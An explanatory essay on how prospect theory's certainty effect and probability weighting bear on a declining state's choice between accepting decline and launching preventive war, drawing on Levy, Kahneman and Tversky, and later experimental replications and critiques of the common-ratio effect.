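# The certainty effect and probability weighting in the choice between certain decline and risky war

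## Accepting decline or going to war: the choice and the theory used to study it

A state is in relative decline when a rival's military power grows faster than its own. Its leaders may expect that in ten years they will be clearly weaker and the rival will make demands they cannot refuse. They can accept that future, or they can use force now, while force might still prevent it. The first option is *certain decline* if the leaders treat the loss of position as sure to happen. The second is *risky war*, which might preserve the state's standing but might also end in something much worse than decline, even a nuclear exchange.

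Research on choice under risk is relevant to the decision between accepting decline and going to war because people do not weigh sure and possible losses in strict proportion to their probabilities. The best-known account of how people weigh them is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based on a series of experiments. Political scientists have applied the theory to war since the 1980s.

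### Preventive war

Preventive war is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, describes its logic as "better now than later". Leaders who follow this logic fear that decline will weaken their bargaining position, bring growing demands from the stronger rival, and lead to a later war on worse terms. The immediate dispute between the two states is secondary. In 1914, German leaders believed they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France.

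Pre-emption differs from preventive war, although politicians often blur the two. A state pre-empts when it believes that an attack on it is about to come and wants the advantage of striking first. Its leaders would prefer no war at all, whereas leaders who choose preventive war want to fight soon rather than risk fighting later. In the 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy classifies Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its later strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive. The distinction is less sharp when decline comes quickly, because a state with little time left to rearm or find allies is in a position much like that of a state expecting attack, and its incentive to use force rises.

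Decline does not lead to war by itself. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from acquiring nuclear weapons. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motivation, which is one cause of war among several, because it was not a sufficient cause of any known war. The motivation is stronger when leaders expect the shift in power to be large, fast and permanent, when they think the rival will exploit its advantage, and when they think their chances in a war now are good. It is weaker when they have other ways to protect themselves, such as allies, more weapons or economic recovery. An analysis limited to certain decline and risky war therefore leaves out the choice facing a leader who thinks one of these alternatives is workable.

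The word "certain" needs similar care. Bismarck said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death", and the remark has force because death is certain, whereas a state's decline may not be. Preventive war is a gamble, but Levy points out that doing nothing is one too. The rival's growth may stall, its intentions may turn out to be mild, or the declining state may find new allies. Levy notes in the 1987 article that even statesmen who call a future war "inevitable" presumably mean only that it is very likely. The psychology of the choice depends on whether leaders *treat* decline as certain. People sometimes round a high probability up to certainty, and then give the outcome the full weight of a sure thing.

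### Expected utility

Analyses of risky choices usually start from expected utility. Each possible outcome has a utility, which measures how much the decision-maker wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a leader scores the state's present position at 100, inferiority to the rival at 60, and defeat in war at 0. War offers a 70 percent chance of keeping the present position and a 30 percent chance of defeat. Its expected utility is 70, which is higher than the 60 from accepting decline, so the leader fights. If the chance of success falls to 50 percent, the expected utility of war falls to 50 and the leader accepts decline.

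In this calculation, the leader scores final positions, without regard to whether each is better or worse than today's. Every ten-point change in the chance of success moves the score for war by the same amount, whether the chance goes from 50 to 60 percent or from 90 to 100. Many theorists have defended expected utility both as a rule for how people should choose and as a description of how they do. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that it might be a sound rule but rejected it as a description.

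### The parts of prospect theory

A *prospect* is an option written as a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. In prospect theory, a person first frames the options by settling what the outcomes are and what to compare them with. The person then evaluates the options.

Framing sets the *reference point*, the position from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. It is usually the status quo. McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, compares it to the opposing team's score, because a team's own total means little until one knows whether it is higher or lower. For leaders who measure from the present balance of power, decline is a loss, and a war that preserves the balance only avoids that loss. Leaders who had already come to terms with decline would see the same successful war as a gain, so they might choose differently even if the facts were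 identical.

The *value function* describes how good or bad a gain or loss of a given size feels. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each additional unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before it, which is called diminishing sensitivity. For example, the difference between losing no provinces and losing one feels larger than the difference between losing ten and losing eleven.

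Prospect theory replaces probabilities with *decision weights*, which measure how much an outcome's probability influences the choice. An impossible outcome has no weight and a certain one has full weight, but in between, weight does not rise in proportion to probability. It rises steeply just above zero, slowly through the middle, and steeply again just before certainty. In an example from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), adding ten percentage points to the chance of winning a prize has more effect when the chance rises from 0 to 10 percent, or from 90 to 100, than when it rises from 30 to 40 or from 60 to 70. People therefore tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones.

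To *overweight* a probability is to give a known probability too much influence on a decision, whereas to *overestimate* it is to believe that an event is more likely than it is. A leader may fully accept an adviser's figure of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war and still let it influence the decision as if it were 5 percent. The two ideas are easy to confuse. McDermott illustrates overweighting with the common belief that murders outnumber suicides, but people who hold that belief are wrong about the frequencies. Better intelligence can correct an overestimate but may not reduce overweighting, because the leader already has the right number.

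### Loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and the certainty effect

The *certainty effect* is the extra weight people give to outcomes they regard as certain, compared with outcomes that are merely probable. Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Writers on war often conflate it with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity under the general claim that people take risks to avoid losses. An example shows how the three differ.

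Suppose a state would lose 50 units of whatever its leaders value if it accepted decline. If it went to war, it would have an even chance of losing 100 units or nothing. The average loss is 50 units either way, so a leader who cared only about averages would be indifferent between the two.

If loss aversion makes every loss hurt twice as much as an equal gain would please, the sure loss of 50 feels like 100, and the even chance of losing 100 feels like an even chance of losing 200. The two options are still equally bad, because loss aversion has doubled both losses. Loss aversion changes only how losses weigh against gains, so it does not affect a choice in which every outcome is a loss or no change.

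Diminishing sensitivity does break the tie. The second 50 units of loss hurt less than the first 50, so losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50. The leader therefore prefers war, with its even chance of losing 100, to a certain loss of 50.

The certainty effect also makes war look better than a sure loss of equal expected value, even without diminishing sensitivity. If losing 100 feels exactly twice as bad as losing 50, a leader still gives the sure loss of 50 its full weight but gives the even chance of losing 100 a weight of somewhat less than one half. War therefore feels less bad than the sure loss.

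Only the certainty effect concerns probability. Loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity describe how bad an outcome feels once it has happened, whatever its odds were. Tversky and Kahneman also apply the term "diminishing sensitivity" to probability, because people are most sensitive to changes in probability near impossibility and certainty, just as they are most sensitive to gains and losses near the reference point. This can be confusing, so the term is clearer when kept for the size of outcomes.

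Diminishing sensitivity and the certainty effect both push a leader towards war in this example, so the decision to fight does not show which of them was at work. If the certainty effect was the cause, persuading the leader that decline is only likely should make war noticeably less attractive, whereas with diminishing sensitivity this would help only to the extent that it lowered the expected loss. Levy's 1987 article already applied the certainty effect to declining states, in a footnote on why people gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. The footnote gives the steeper slope of the value function for losses as another reason, but that slope, known as loss aversion, cannot explain a preference between two options that contain only losses.

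Loss aversion matters again if war might leave the state better off than it is today, say with the rival permanently disarmed. It gives that possible gain little weight relative to the possible losses, which is a reason against fighting. Loss aversion would also favour peace if leaders had adjusted to decline and took the lower position as their reference point. Both results are odd, given how often writers cite loss aversion to explain desperate wars.

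### Why the theory pulls in two directions

If decline is certain and defeat in war is only probable, the certainty effect favours war, because the leader gives the sure loss its full weight but gives a likely defeat less weight than its probability warrants. The effect should favour peace for the rising state, which is nearly certain to gain as long as peace lasts. Levy draws that conclusion in disagreement with the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who had expected the rising challenger to start the war.

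But risky war usually carries another danger, a small chance of catastrophe. The weighting curve is also steep near zero, so leaders can give a small probability of a terrible loss far more weight than its size justifies. Prospect theory explains insurance in the same way. A homeowner accepts a sure loss, the premium, to avoid a small chance of a much larger one from a fire. Accepting decline to avoid nuclear war has the same structure, but the sure loss is much greater than an insurance premium.

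Both pulls come from the steepness of prospect theory's probability weighting curve at its two ends, and the theory does not determine in advance which is stronger. This is a problem for the simplified version used in political science, in which people avoid risks when they are ahead and take them when they are behind. McDermott even argues that an analyst needs to know only whether leaders see themselves in a position of gain or loss to predict their attitude to risk. But the same chapter quotes Kahneman and Tversky on how the pattern reverses for unlikely losses, where people tend to become cautious. A state that is losing ground to a nuclear-armed rival faces both a sure loss and an unlikely disaster, so the simplified version cannot reliably predict its attitude to risk.

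Tversky and Kahneman warn that the weighting curve is irregular near its endpoints, and that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. A leader who overweights a 1 percent chance of nuclear war has a strong reason to accept decline, while one who dismisses the same chance as too remote to think about lacks that reason and is left with only the pull towards war.

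Applying the theory to governments rather than individuals takes some caution. *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science* (Levy 2003) surveys its uses in American politics, international relations and law, and closes with the conceptual and methodological problems they face. One is that leaders have to guess their odds, whereas gamblers can know theirs, and for nuclear war there is almost no record to guess from. McDermott answers that high office does not free anyone from ordinary habits of mind, and that the theory can still apply where probabilities are subjective. That seems right, but an analyst then has to find out what leaders believed the odds to be before asking how they weighted them.

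### What an analyst has to do

The work falls into five steps.

1. Fix the leader's reference point, then write certain decline and risky war as prospects, with the outcomes and probabilities as the leader sees them.
2. Establish whether the leader really treats decline as certain, and estimate how much extra weight that certainty adds to the loss.
3. Judge whether the leader is likely to overweight the small chance of nuclear escalation (the growth of a conventional war or limited attack into the use of nuclear weapons) or to ignore it.
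4. Combine the values with the decision weights to find which option the leader would prefer, and see how easily the answer changes when the estimates do.
5. Test the result against historical decisions and experiments, and against the prediction from expected utility. A leader who weighs every probability correctly will still choose war if decline looks bad enough and victory likely enough, so a decision to fight is not in itself evidence of the certainty effect.

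## Writing down the two options with their outcomes and probabilities

Leaders rarely leave a list of outcomes and odds, so an analyst has to build one from minutes, letters and memoranda. The analyst first fixes a time horizon, then lists the possible outcomes of accepting decline and of going to war, then assigns probabilities, and lastly marks the outcomes that the leader treats as certain. The order matters because an analyst who begins with the odds of victory can easily overlook other outcomes.

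### The time horizon

Both options should cover the same period, because most losses from war come early and most losses from decline come late. Over two years, almost any war looks worse than almost any decline. The period should be the one the leader had in mind. German leaders in 1914 were thinking about 1917, when they expected Russia to have finished its army reforms and modernised its railways.

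The choice of time horizon can even determine whether the list shows a decline at all. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for their policy of appeasement. A list covering only the next three years would have shown Britain losing ground, but a longer one would have included the recovery its leaders expected.

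Elected leaders may give little weight to the distant future, because they suffer the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the harm from delay to their successors. However, Levy cites evidence that people discount future gains more heavily than future losses. If so, a distant decline would still influence a decision that a distant benefit would not.

### What decline and war lead to

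In the 1987 article, Levy says the strength of the preventive motivation depends on four expectations: how fast the state is declining, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses. The chance of winning now belongs in the list for war. The other three describe what happens if the state does not fight, so decline is also a prospect with several possible outcomes.

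The margin of inferiority determines how large the losses are, whether they come through concessions or in a later war. The probability of that war divides the outcomes into two groups, because the state might keep the peace through concessions or fight anyway from a weaker position. The rate of decline determines when the losses begin and how long the state has to prevent them. According to Levy, leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise also treat the speed of its rise as a sign of how far it will go. An analyst should watch for this, because a leader may then count the same evidence twice, in estimating both the speed and the size of the decline.

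The list should include every loss the leader counts, including domestic ones. Some historians argue that German and Austro-Hungarian leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they feared social democracy and disorder at home. If a leader expects a humiliating concession to bring down the regime, that loss belongs under decline. It also belongs under war if defeat would have the same effect.

Levy points out that victory and defeat are ends of a continuous range. A workable list of outcomes might include a quick victory, a costly victory, a stalemate, a defeat and nuclear escalation. For a limited strike, the analyst needs to know whether it would destroy the rival's new capability, whether the rival would retaliate, and how soon it could rebuild. The analyst should list any gains from conquest separately, because a state may want its neighbour's territory whether or not it is declining.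 An analyst who combines that gain with the loss avoided will mistake an ordinary war of expansion for a preventive one.

### Attaching probabilities

The probabilities are again the leader's own, and those under each option must add up to 100 percent. Sometimes figures are available. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis in *War and Misperception* (1988). More often there are only words such as "probable", and the analyst should write down a range, say 20 to 40 percent, and do the calculation for both ends.

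A leader's estimates for the two options may not be independent. Jervis suggests that leaders who are pessimistic about diplomacy and the long-run military balance may exaggerate their chance of winning now, because they want to believe that an intolerable situation has a solution. An analyst can look for this by dating the estimates. If confidence in victory rose as the forecast of decline grew worse, without new military information, the increase probably came from the need for a solution.

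The rival's estimates provide another check on the listed probabilities. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, a paper on errors of judgement that favour aggressive policies, note that wars generally occur when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. At least one side must then be overconfident. This is overestimation, which affects the listed probabilities before any overweighting occurs.

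### How a likely decline comes to count as certain

The simpler way for a leader to come to see a likely decline as certain is to round up its probability. McDermott describes rounding as part of the editing that people do before they compare their options. As an example of a near-certainty that didn't happen, she cites the newspaper headline announcing Harry Truman's defeat in the 1948 presidential election, which Truman held up after he won.

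Forecasts of decline are easy to round up to certainty because they have several steps, each of which can look safe to assume. Suppose a forecast requires five things: the rival's economy keeps growing, its government turns that growth into weapons, the declining state fails to catch up, its allies fail to help, and the rival uses its strength to make demands. If each step is 90 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is only 59 percent. A leader who rounds each step up to 100 percent will conclude that the decline is certain.

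In *pseudocertainty*, people treat an outcome as certain even though it depends on an earlier, uncertain stage. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, demonstrated this with a two-stage game. Players had a 75 percent chance of leaving with nothing after the first stage and a 25 percent chance of reaching the second, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose between these before the game began, and 74 percent chose the sure $30. Another group saw the same odds multiplied out, as a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and 58 percent chose the chance of $45. The first group had apparently ignored the risk of being eliminated in the first stage.

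The same article describes a version with losses, which is closer to the problem of decline. Respondents imagined an epidemic that would threaten lives only if a particular virus carried it, which had a probability of 10 percent. In that case, one programme would lose 75 lives for sure, and the other would have an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Most preferred the gamble, as they did when the loss of 75 lives really was certain. When the choice was instead between a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 percent chance of losing 100, most preferred the smaller loss. The article gives no percentages of respondents for these versions, so it does not establish how strong the effect is for losses. But it does suggest that pseudocertainty can make a danger with a probability of only 10 percent feel certain, which rounding could not do.

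Kahneman and Renshon apply the idea to the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured in 1967 and agreed in 1978 to return to Egypt. Holding the Sinai would certainly help Israel if another war came, and Israeli hawks rested their case on that advantage. They gave less thought to how likely war was and whether returning the territory would make it less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that if Israel kept the Sinai it faced a 40 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of losing if war came, which makes a 4 percent chance of a lost war. If returning it raised the chance of losing to 20 percent but cut the chance of war to 10 percent, the chance of a lost war would fall to 2 percent. Someone who considered only what happens if war comes would see the chance of losing double and miss that the overall chance of a lost war had halved.

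The decades of peace that followed are some evidence that the hawks were wrong, but not the strong evidence that Kahneman and Renshon take them to be. An unlikely outcome can still happen, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1980s if Israel had kept the Sinai. Kahneman and Renshon concede that no one can prove a bias caused a particular decision, and they offer their list of biases as hypotheses for historians to check.

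The experiments also differ from the choice between decline and war. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to ignore an early stage when one of its results would leave every option with the same outcome. In their game, a player eliminated at the first stage gets nothing, whichever option he or she chose. In the choice between decline and war, the outcomes still differ if the rival never uses its strength, because accepting decline will have done the state little harm, while war will already have done it a great deal. A leader who ignores that possibility leaves out the case in which war was unnecessary. It is plausible that leaders do this, but the experiments do not show it directly.

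Historical analogies can have the same effect. McDermott gives the example of European leaders in 1956 who believed that the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was another Hitler. If they were right, concessions were bound to lead to more aggression, but it was uncertain whether they were right. McDermott adds that the error can also make an adversary look less malicious than he is, so pseudocertainty need not favour hawks.

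The analyst's last task is to mark which outcomes the leader treated as certain. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, said in 1912 that he believed a war "to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better". He treated a future war as certain, which is different from treating a loss of position as certain. For someone who believes this, accepting decline means fighting later rather than staying at peace. Plans are better evidence than such remarks, because officials may call a war inevitable to win an argument. A government that prepares for the possibility that its rival's growth will stall does not regard decline as certain, even if its ministers say it is.

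### A numerical example

The table gives an example using an arbitrary scale of loss, where zero is the state's present position. The leader treats decline as certain, with a loss of 100. A war either prevents the decline with no net loss or fails with a loss of 140, which can be thought of as 100 from the decline plus 40 from the fighting. The second version moves 2 percentage points of probability from this failure to a nuclear war with a loss of 2,000.

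| Option | Outcome | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept decline | Lasting inferiority, treated as certain | 100% | 100 |
| War, first version | Decline prevented | 25% | 0 |
| | War fails | 75% | 140 |
| War, second version | Decline prevented | 25% | 0 |
| | War fails without nuclear use | 73% | 140 |
| | Nuclear war | 2% | 2,000 |

The average loss from war is 105 in the first version and 142.2 in the second, so a leader who went by averages would accept decline in both. A leader who follows prospect theory might choose differently, depending on the values and decision weights, which come later.

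The first version resembles a choice Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students, between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The average loss was the same either way, and 87 percent took the gamble. In the table, war is slightly worse than decline on average, so a leader who prefers war accepts a larger expected loss for a chance of losing nothing.

The entry of 100 for decline means a sure loss of 100, not an average loss of 100. An 80 percent chance of losing 125, with a 20 percent chance of losing nothing, has the same average, but neither outcome is certain, so the certainty effect would not apply. An analyst who replaces an uncertain decline with its average therefore introduces the certainty that the method is meant to detect.

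The entries also depend on the reference point. For a leader who had already accepted decline, they would be zero for decline, a gain of 100 for a successful war, a loss of 40 for a failed one and a loss of 1,900 for a nuclear war. Loss aversion would then count against fighting.

### Errors in describing the options

One common error is to compare decline with victory instead of with war. In the table, this would mean comparing a loss of 100 with a loss of zero, which would make war look far better. A planning paper shows this error if it describes the world after victory in detail but has no entry for defeat, as does a list of outcomes for war whose probabilities add up to less than 100 percent. Leaders who choose a war they will probably lose have not necessarily made this mistake. Jervis argues that such a choice can be rational if victory would bring a large gain and defeat would be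 little worse than the concessions needed to avoid war.

Another error is to assume that victory ends the decline for good. Levy points out that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the rival could rebuild within a few years. The war may also weaken the victor against other powers. Possible signs of this error are a plan with no date by which the rival might recover, or a rival whose advantage comes from its population or industry when the war would leave both largely intact. In the example, 25 percent is the chance of a victory that lasts to the end of the time horizon. If it were only the chance of winning, and half of all victories only delayed the decline, the chance of losing nothing would fall to 12.5 percent and the average loss from war would rise from 105 to 122.5.

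Leaders and analysts also leave out waiting, bargaining and limited force. Phrases such as "we have no choice" are a warning sign, especially if nobody recorded the likely results of a third option. Waiting a year may reduce the chance of victory, but it may also reveal whether the rival's growth is slowing, and the state can still fight afterwards. Bargaining is difficult when power is shifting, because the rival may have little reason to keep its promises once it is stronger, but it may still be worth trying. Suppose that talks in the example had an even chance of producing a settlement with a loss of 40, and otherwise left the state with the full loss of 100 from decline. The average loss would be 70, which is lower than for either option in the table.

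Limited force is a third option and needs its own list of outcomes and probabilities, including the chance that the target's response turns a single strike into a general war. Levy suggests that limited preventive attacks may be more common when leaders do not regard a larger war as inevitable, so a belief that war is inevitable may explain why limited force is missing from the options.

Leaders sometimes have good reason to exclude an alternative. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israel tried to obtain weapons from France and the United States. When it failed to get them, its leaders had a stronger incentive for preventive war. An analyst who finds that leaders tried an alternative and failed can reasonably leave it off the list for the period when it was unavailable.

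## Measuring how much certainty adds to a loss

After establishing that a leader treats decline as certain, an analyst estimates how much worse the certainty makes the decline look. Experimenters separate the certainty effect from diminishing sensitivity by keeping the losses the same and changing only the probabilities.

### Allais's problem and its version with losses

The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the method in 1953. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) recounts one of his examples, in which a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a 98 percent chance of 500 million, but prefers a 0.98 percent chance of 500 million to a 1 percent chance of 100 million. Allais divided both probabilities by 100, which should make no difference to someone who maximises expected utility. Economists call the switch the common-ratio effect,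 and a pair of choices built this way is a *common-ratio test*.

Kahneman and Tversky used smaller sums and divided the probabilities by four. They gave each problem to 95 people, first with gains and then with losses. The money was hypothetical and in Israeli pounds. The median family's net income at the time was about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Share choosing the 4,000 option | Share choosing the 3,000 option |
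|---|---|---|
| Gains, with a sure option | 20% (80% chance of winning) | 80% (certain to win) |
| Gains, scaled down | 65% (20% chance of winning) | 35% (25% chance of winning) |
| Losses, with a sure option (Problem 3′) | 92% (80% chance of losing) | 8% (certain to lose) |
| Losses, scaled down (Problem 4′) | 42% (20% chance of losing) | 58% (25% chance of losing) |

In Problem 3′, 92 percent of respondents chose a gamble that loses 3,200 on average over a sure loss of 3,000. In Problem 4′, the majority preferred a 25 percent chance of losing 3,000 to a 20 percent chance of losing 4,000.

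That 58 percent majority was not statistically significant, because a sample of 95 from an evenly divided population would split at least this unevenly about one time in seven. But the fall in the share choosing the larger loss, from 92 to 42 percent, is far too big to be due to chance.

### Why expected utility cannot produce both majorities

Let *a* stand for how bad it is to lose 3,000 and *b* for how bad it is to lose 4,000, where losing nothing counts as zero. Under expected utility theory, a person multiplies the badness of each loss by its probability and picks the option with the smaller result.

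1. Someone who gambles in Problem 3′ must find 0.80*b* smaller than *a*. A loss of 3,000 is then more than 80 percent as bad as a loss of 4,000.
2. Someone who prefers the smaller loss in Problem 4′ must find 0.25*a* smaller than 0.20*b*. Multiplying both sides by four gives *a* smaller than 0.80*b*, so a loss of 3,000 is less than 80 percent as bad as a loss of 4,000.

No values of *a* and *b* satisfy both conditions.

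The curvature of the value function cannot explain the switch either, so the switch has to come from how people treat the probabilities. With diminishing sensitivity, a loss of 3,000 is more than three-quarters as bad as a loss of 4,000. If it were 82 percent as bad, that would explain the gambling in Problem 3′. But the losses are the same in Problem 4′, so a person with that value function and undistorted probabilities would choose the larger, less likely loss there too.

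This does not prove that certainty is unique. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar switch when they scaled down a 90 percent and a 45 percent chance of loss to fractions of a percent, and neither of those options was certain. A 1977 draft of their paper gives more direct evidence. Most people preferred a 95 percent chance of losing 850 to a sure loss of 750. When Kahneman and Tversky lowered both probabilities by 45 percentage points, instead of dividing them, most people preferred a 55 percent chance of losing 750 to a 50 percent chance of losing 850. Under expected utility, the first preference requires the smaller loss to be more than 95 percent as bad as the larger one, and the second requires it to be less than 91 percent as bad. The last five points before certainty therefore counted for more than five points in the middle of the range. This comparison is the relevant one for a leader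 who rounds a 95 percent chance of decline up to 100, although the draft reports only which option the majority chose, not how large that majority was.

### What the choices imply about decision weights

Replacing probabilities with decision weights makes the choices in the two loss problems consistent if people are more sensitive to a proportional change in probability when it leads to certainty than when it occurs between lower probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky call this property *subproportionality*.

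Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.65 to an 80 percent chance, 0.29 to a 25 percent chance and 0.25 to a 20 percent chance. Going from 80 percent to certainty and going from 20 to 25 percent both raise the probability by a quarter, but the first raises the weight by 54 percent, from 0.65 to 1, and the second raises it by only 16 percent. A person with these weights will switch preferences between the two problems if losing 3,000 is between 65 and 86 percent as bad as losing 4,000.

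*Subcertainty* means that the weights of an event and its opposite add up to less than the weight of a sure thing. Kahneman and Tversky derived it from the choices of 72 people in a variant of Allais's other example. Of these people, 82 percent preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then removed a 66 percent chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34 percent chance of 2,400 and a 33 percent chance of 2,500. This time, 83 percent chose the chance of 2,500.

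So people valued a 33 percent chance of 2,500 less than an increase in the chance of 2,400 from 66 to 100 percent, but more than an increase from zero to 34 percent. Both increases are 34 percentage points, so the one that ended in certainty must have carried more weight. If the same holds for losses, a loss that depends on a coin toss has less than half the weight of the same loss when it is certain.

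These results establish the direction of the effect better than its size. If people felt losses in exact proportion to the amount, the majority choice in Problem 3′ would require a sure loss to count at least 1.33 times as much as an 80 percent chance of the same loss. The probabilities alone would make it count 1.25 times as much, so certainty need add only about 7 percent, and it could add less with some diminishing sensitivity. The true figure is probably higher for many people, since respondents must have switched despite differing considerably in how they felt about the two losses, but it can't be calculated from the majorities alone.

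### Certainty is not attractive in itself

Almost everyone rejected the sure loss of 3,000, although it had a smaller average loss than the gamble and no variability. A general liking for certainty or dislike of risk therefore doesn't explain why people choose sure gains. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that "certainty increases the aversiveness of losses as well as the desirability of gains". Their 1977 draft uses the same evidence against two other explanations of the effect, regret and a dislike of gambling, because both would favour the sure option for losses as well as gains. An analyst should not, then, expect leaders to accept decline merely because it is predictable.

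Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) explain Allais's results differently, arguing that people are averse to receiving nothing. They report that their experiments support this "zero effect" but give weak or no evidence for a certainty effect. If the idea extends to losses, people may gamble in Problem 3′ because only the gamble offers a chance of losing nothing. In Problem 4′, both options offer that chance. The common-ratio test therefore cannot distinguish the appeal of that chance from a special dislike of sure losses.

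A leader drawn by the chance of losing nothing should become less interested in fighting if even victory would clearly leave the state worse off than before, but one who mainly wants to escape a sure loss might still fight to make the loss smaller.

A separate test of Allais's problem, *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found the usual pattern with gains and its mirror image with losses. In a second experiment, the pattern disappeared when the experimenter listed one outcome as several separate chances of the same amount. Splitting an outcome this way leaves the odds unchanged, so prospect theory has trouble explaining the result. The result also suggests that certainty may have less effect on how people judge a loss when a briefing describes the loss as a series of contingencies, even if their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

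### The replication in nineteen countries

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They used hypothetical money and adjusted the amounts to local incomes. Every participant answered every problem, including both loss problems.

A majority again preferred the gamble to the sure loss. In the scaled-down problem, people split almost evenly, with 51 percent choosing the 20 percent chance of losing 4,000. In 1979, 58 percent had chosen the smaller loss. But the difference between the two problems was still significant, and in the same direction as in 1979, in all 19 countries. It also varied little from country to country, which is some evidence that the effect is not limited to one culture or one generation of students.

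The effects were usually weaker than in the original 1979 study, with 77 percent of the preferences across all problems and countries less lopsided. Ruggeri and colleagues also warn policymakers that a sizeable minority does not choose as prospect theory predicts. An analyst studying one leader cannot know in advance whether that leader belongs to this minority.

### How random error can produce the same pattern

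People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility but misjudges the value of each option by a random amount. If the gap in value between the options is 4 units in the original problem, dividing the probabilities by four reduces it to 1 unit. An error of 2 units is too small to reverse the original preference but large enough to reverse the scaled-down one. Answers to the scaled-down problem are therefore closer to an even split, so fewer people gamble on the larger loss, even though certainty affects no one.

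McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, conclude that researchers can learn little about underlying preferences from most existing experiments without strong assumptions about errors in people's choices. The 51 percent in the replication illustrates the problem, since large errors would also produce a near-even split.

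Errors of this simple kind cannot turn a majority into a minority. If they follow a bell curve, the share choosing the riskier option should fall from 92 percent in Problem 3′ to about 64 percent in Problem 4′, but it fell to 42 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts the effect only when the majority choice reverses between the two problems. They prove that the test is unbiased under several standard models of random choice. The 1979 loss problems show the effect by this standard, although the majority of only 58 percent in Problem 4′ leaves some doubt. The pooled answers to the same problems in the replication do not show it.

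McGranaghan and colleagues also consider a much looser model of error, in which people may choose against their own preference up to half the time, and more often in one problem than in the other. Random error can then explain any shift of up to 50 percentage points. The shift between the two loss problems in 1979 was exactly 50 points, so the model can explain it, but only under assumptions that are hard to believe. 84 percent of people would have to prefer the larger, less likely loss but choose at random in the scaled-down problem. The other 16 percent would have to choose at random in the original problem and make no mistakes in the scaled-down one.

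A test that allows for so much error will also miss real effects. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments in which people chose according to prospect theory, with some random error. The loose standard detected a departure from expected utility in 3 of them, and the stricter majority test detected one in 9,727.

### Choices and valuations give different answers

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people online to value gambles instead of choosing between them. A participant might state what sure amount would be as good as an 80 percent chance of $40, and also what amount, received with a 25 percent chance, would be as good as a 20 percent chance of $40. Under expected utility the two amounts should be equal, but the certainty effect would make the sure amount lower. The experiment found no systematic preference of the kind the certainty effect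 predicts.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are also biased. Unless people are risk-neutral, random errors that average to zero in utility do not average to zero in money, so the average stated amounts can differ or agree for reasons unrelated to certainty. Under one set of assumptions that McGranaghan and colleagues use, almost any pair of averages is compatible with expected utility.

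Evidence from choices is more relevant to war than evidence from valuations, because leaders choose between options rather than price them. Kahneman and Tversky had already argued for measuring decision weights from choices, since people often name a higher price for the option they would turn down. But a strong and general feeling about certainty should appear in valuations too, and it doesn't, which is a reason to expect a modest effect.

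### How often the effect appears, and for whom

Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 versions of the common-ratio test from 39 articles, nearly all of them with gains. They found the usual effect in 59 percent of the versions, no effect in 30 percent and the reverse effect in 11 percent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their stricter test to the same collection and found the effect in 41 percent of the versions and its reverse in 7 percent. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10 percent of the versions.

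Much of the variation comes from the design of the experiments. The effect was more common when experimenters scaled the probabilities down further, when the sure prize was close in size to the prize in the gamble, and when the odds were stated as simple probabilities. Describing the same gambles in several stages or as frequencies reduced the share of people showing the pattern by about 21 percentage points. Larger hypothetical sums made the effect more common, while larger real sums appeared to make it less common, though the latter result is statistically less certain. This makes the experiments harder to apply to war, where the stakes are enormous and real.

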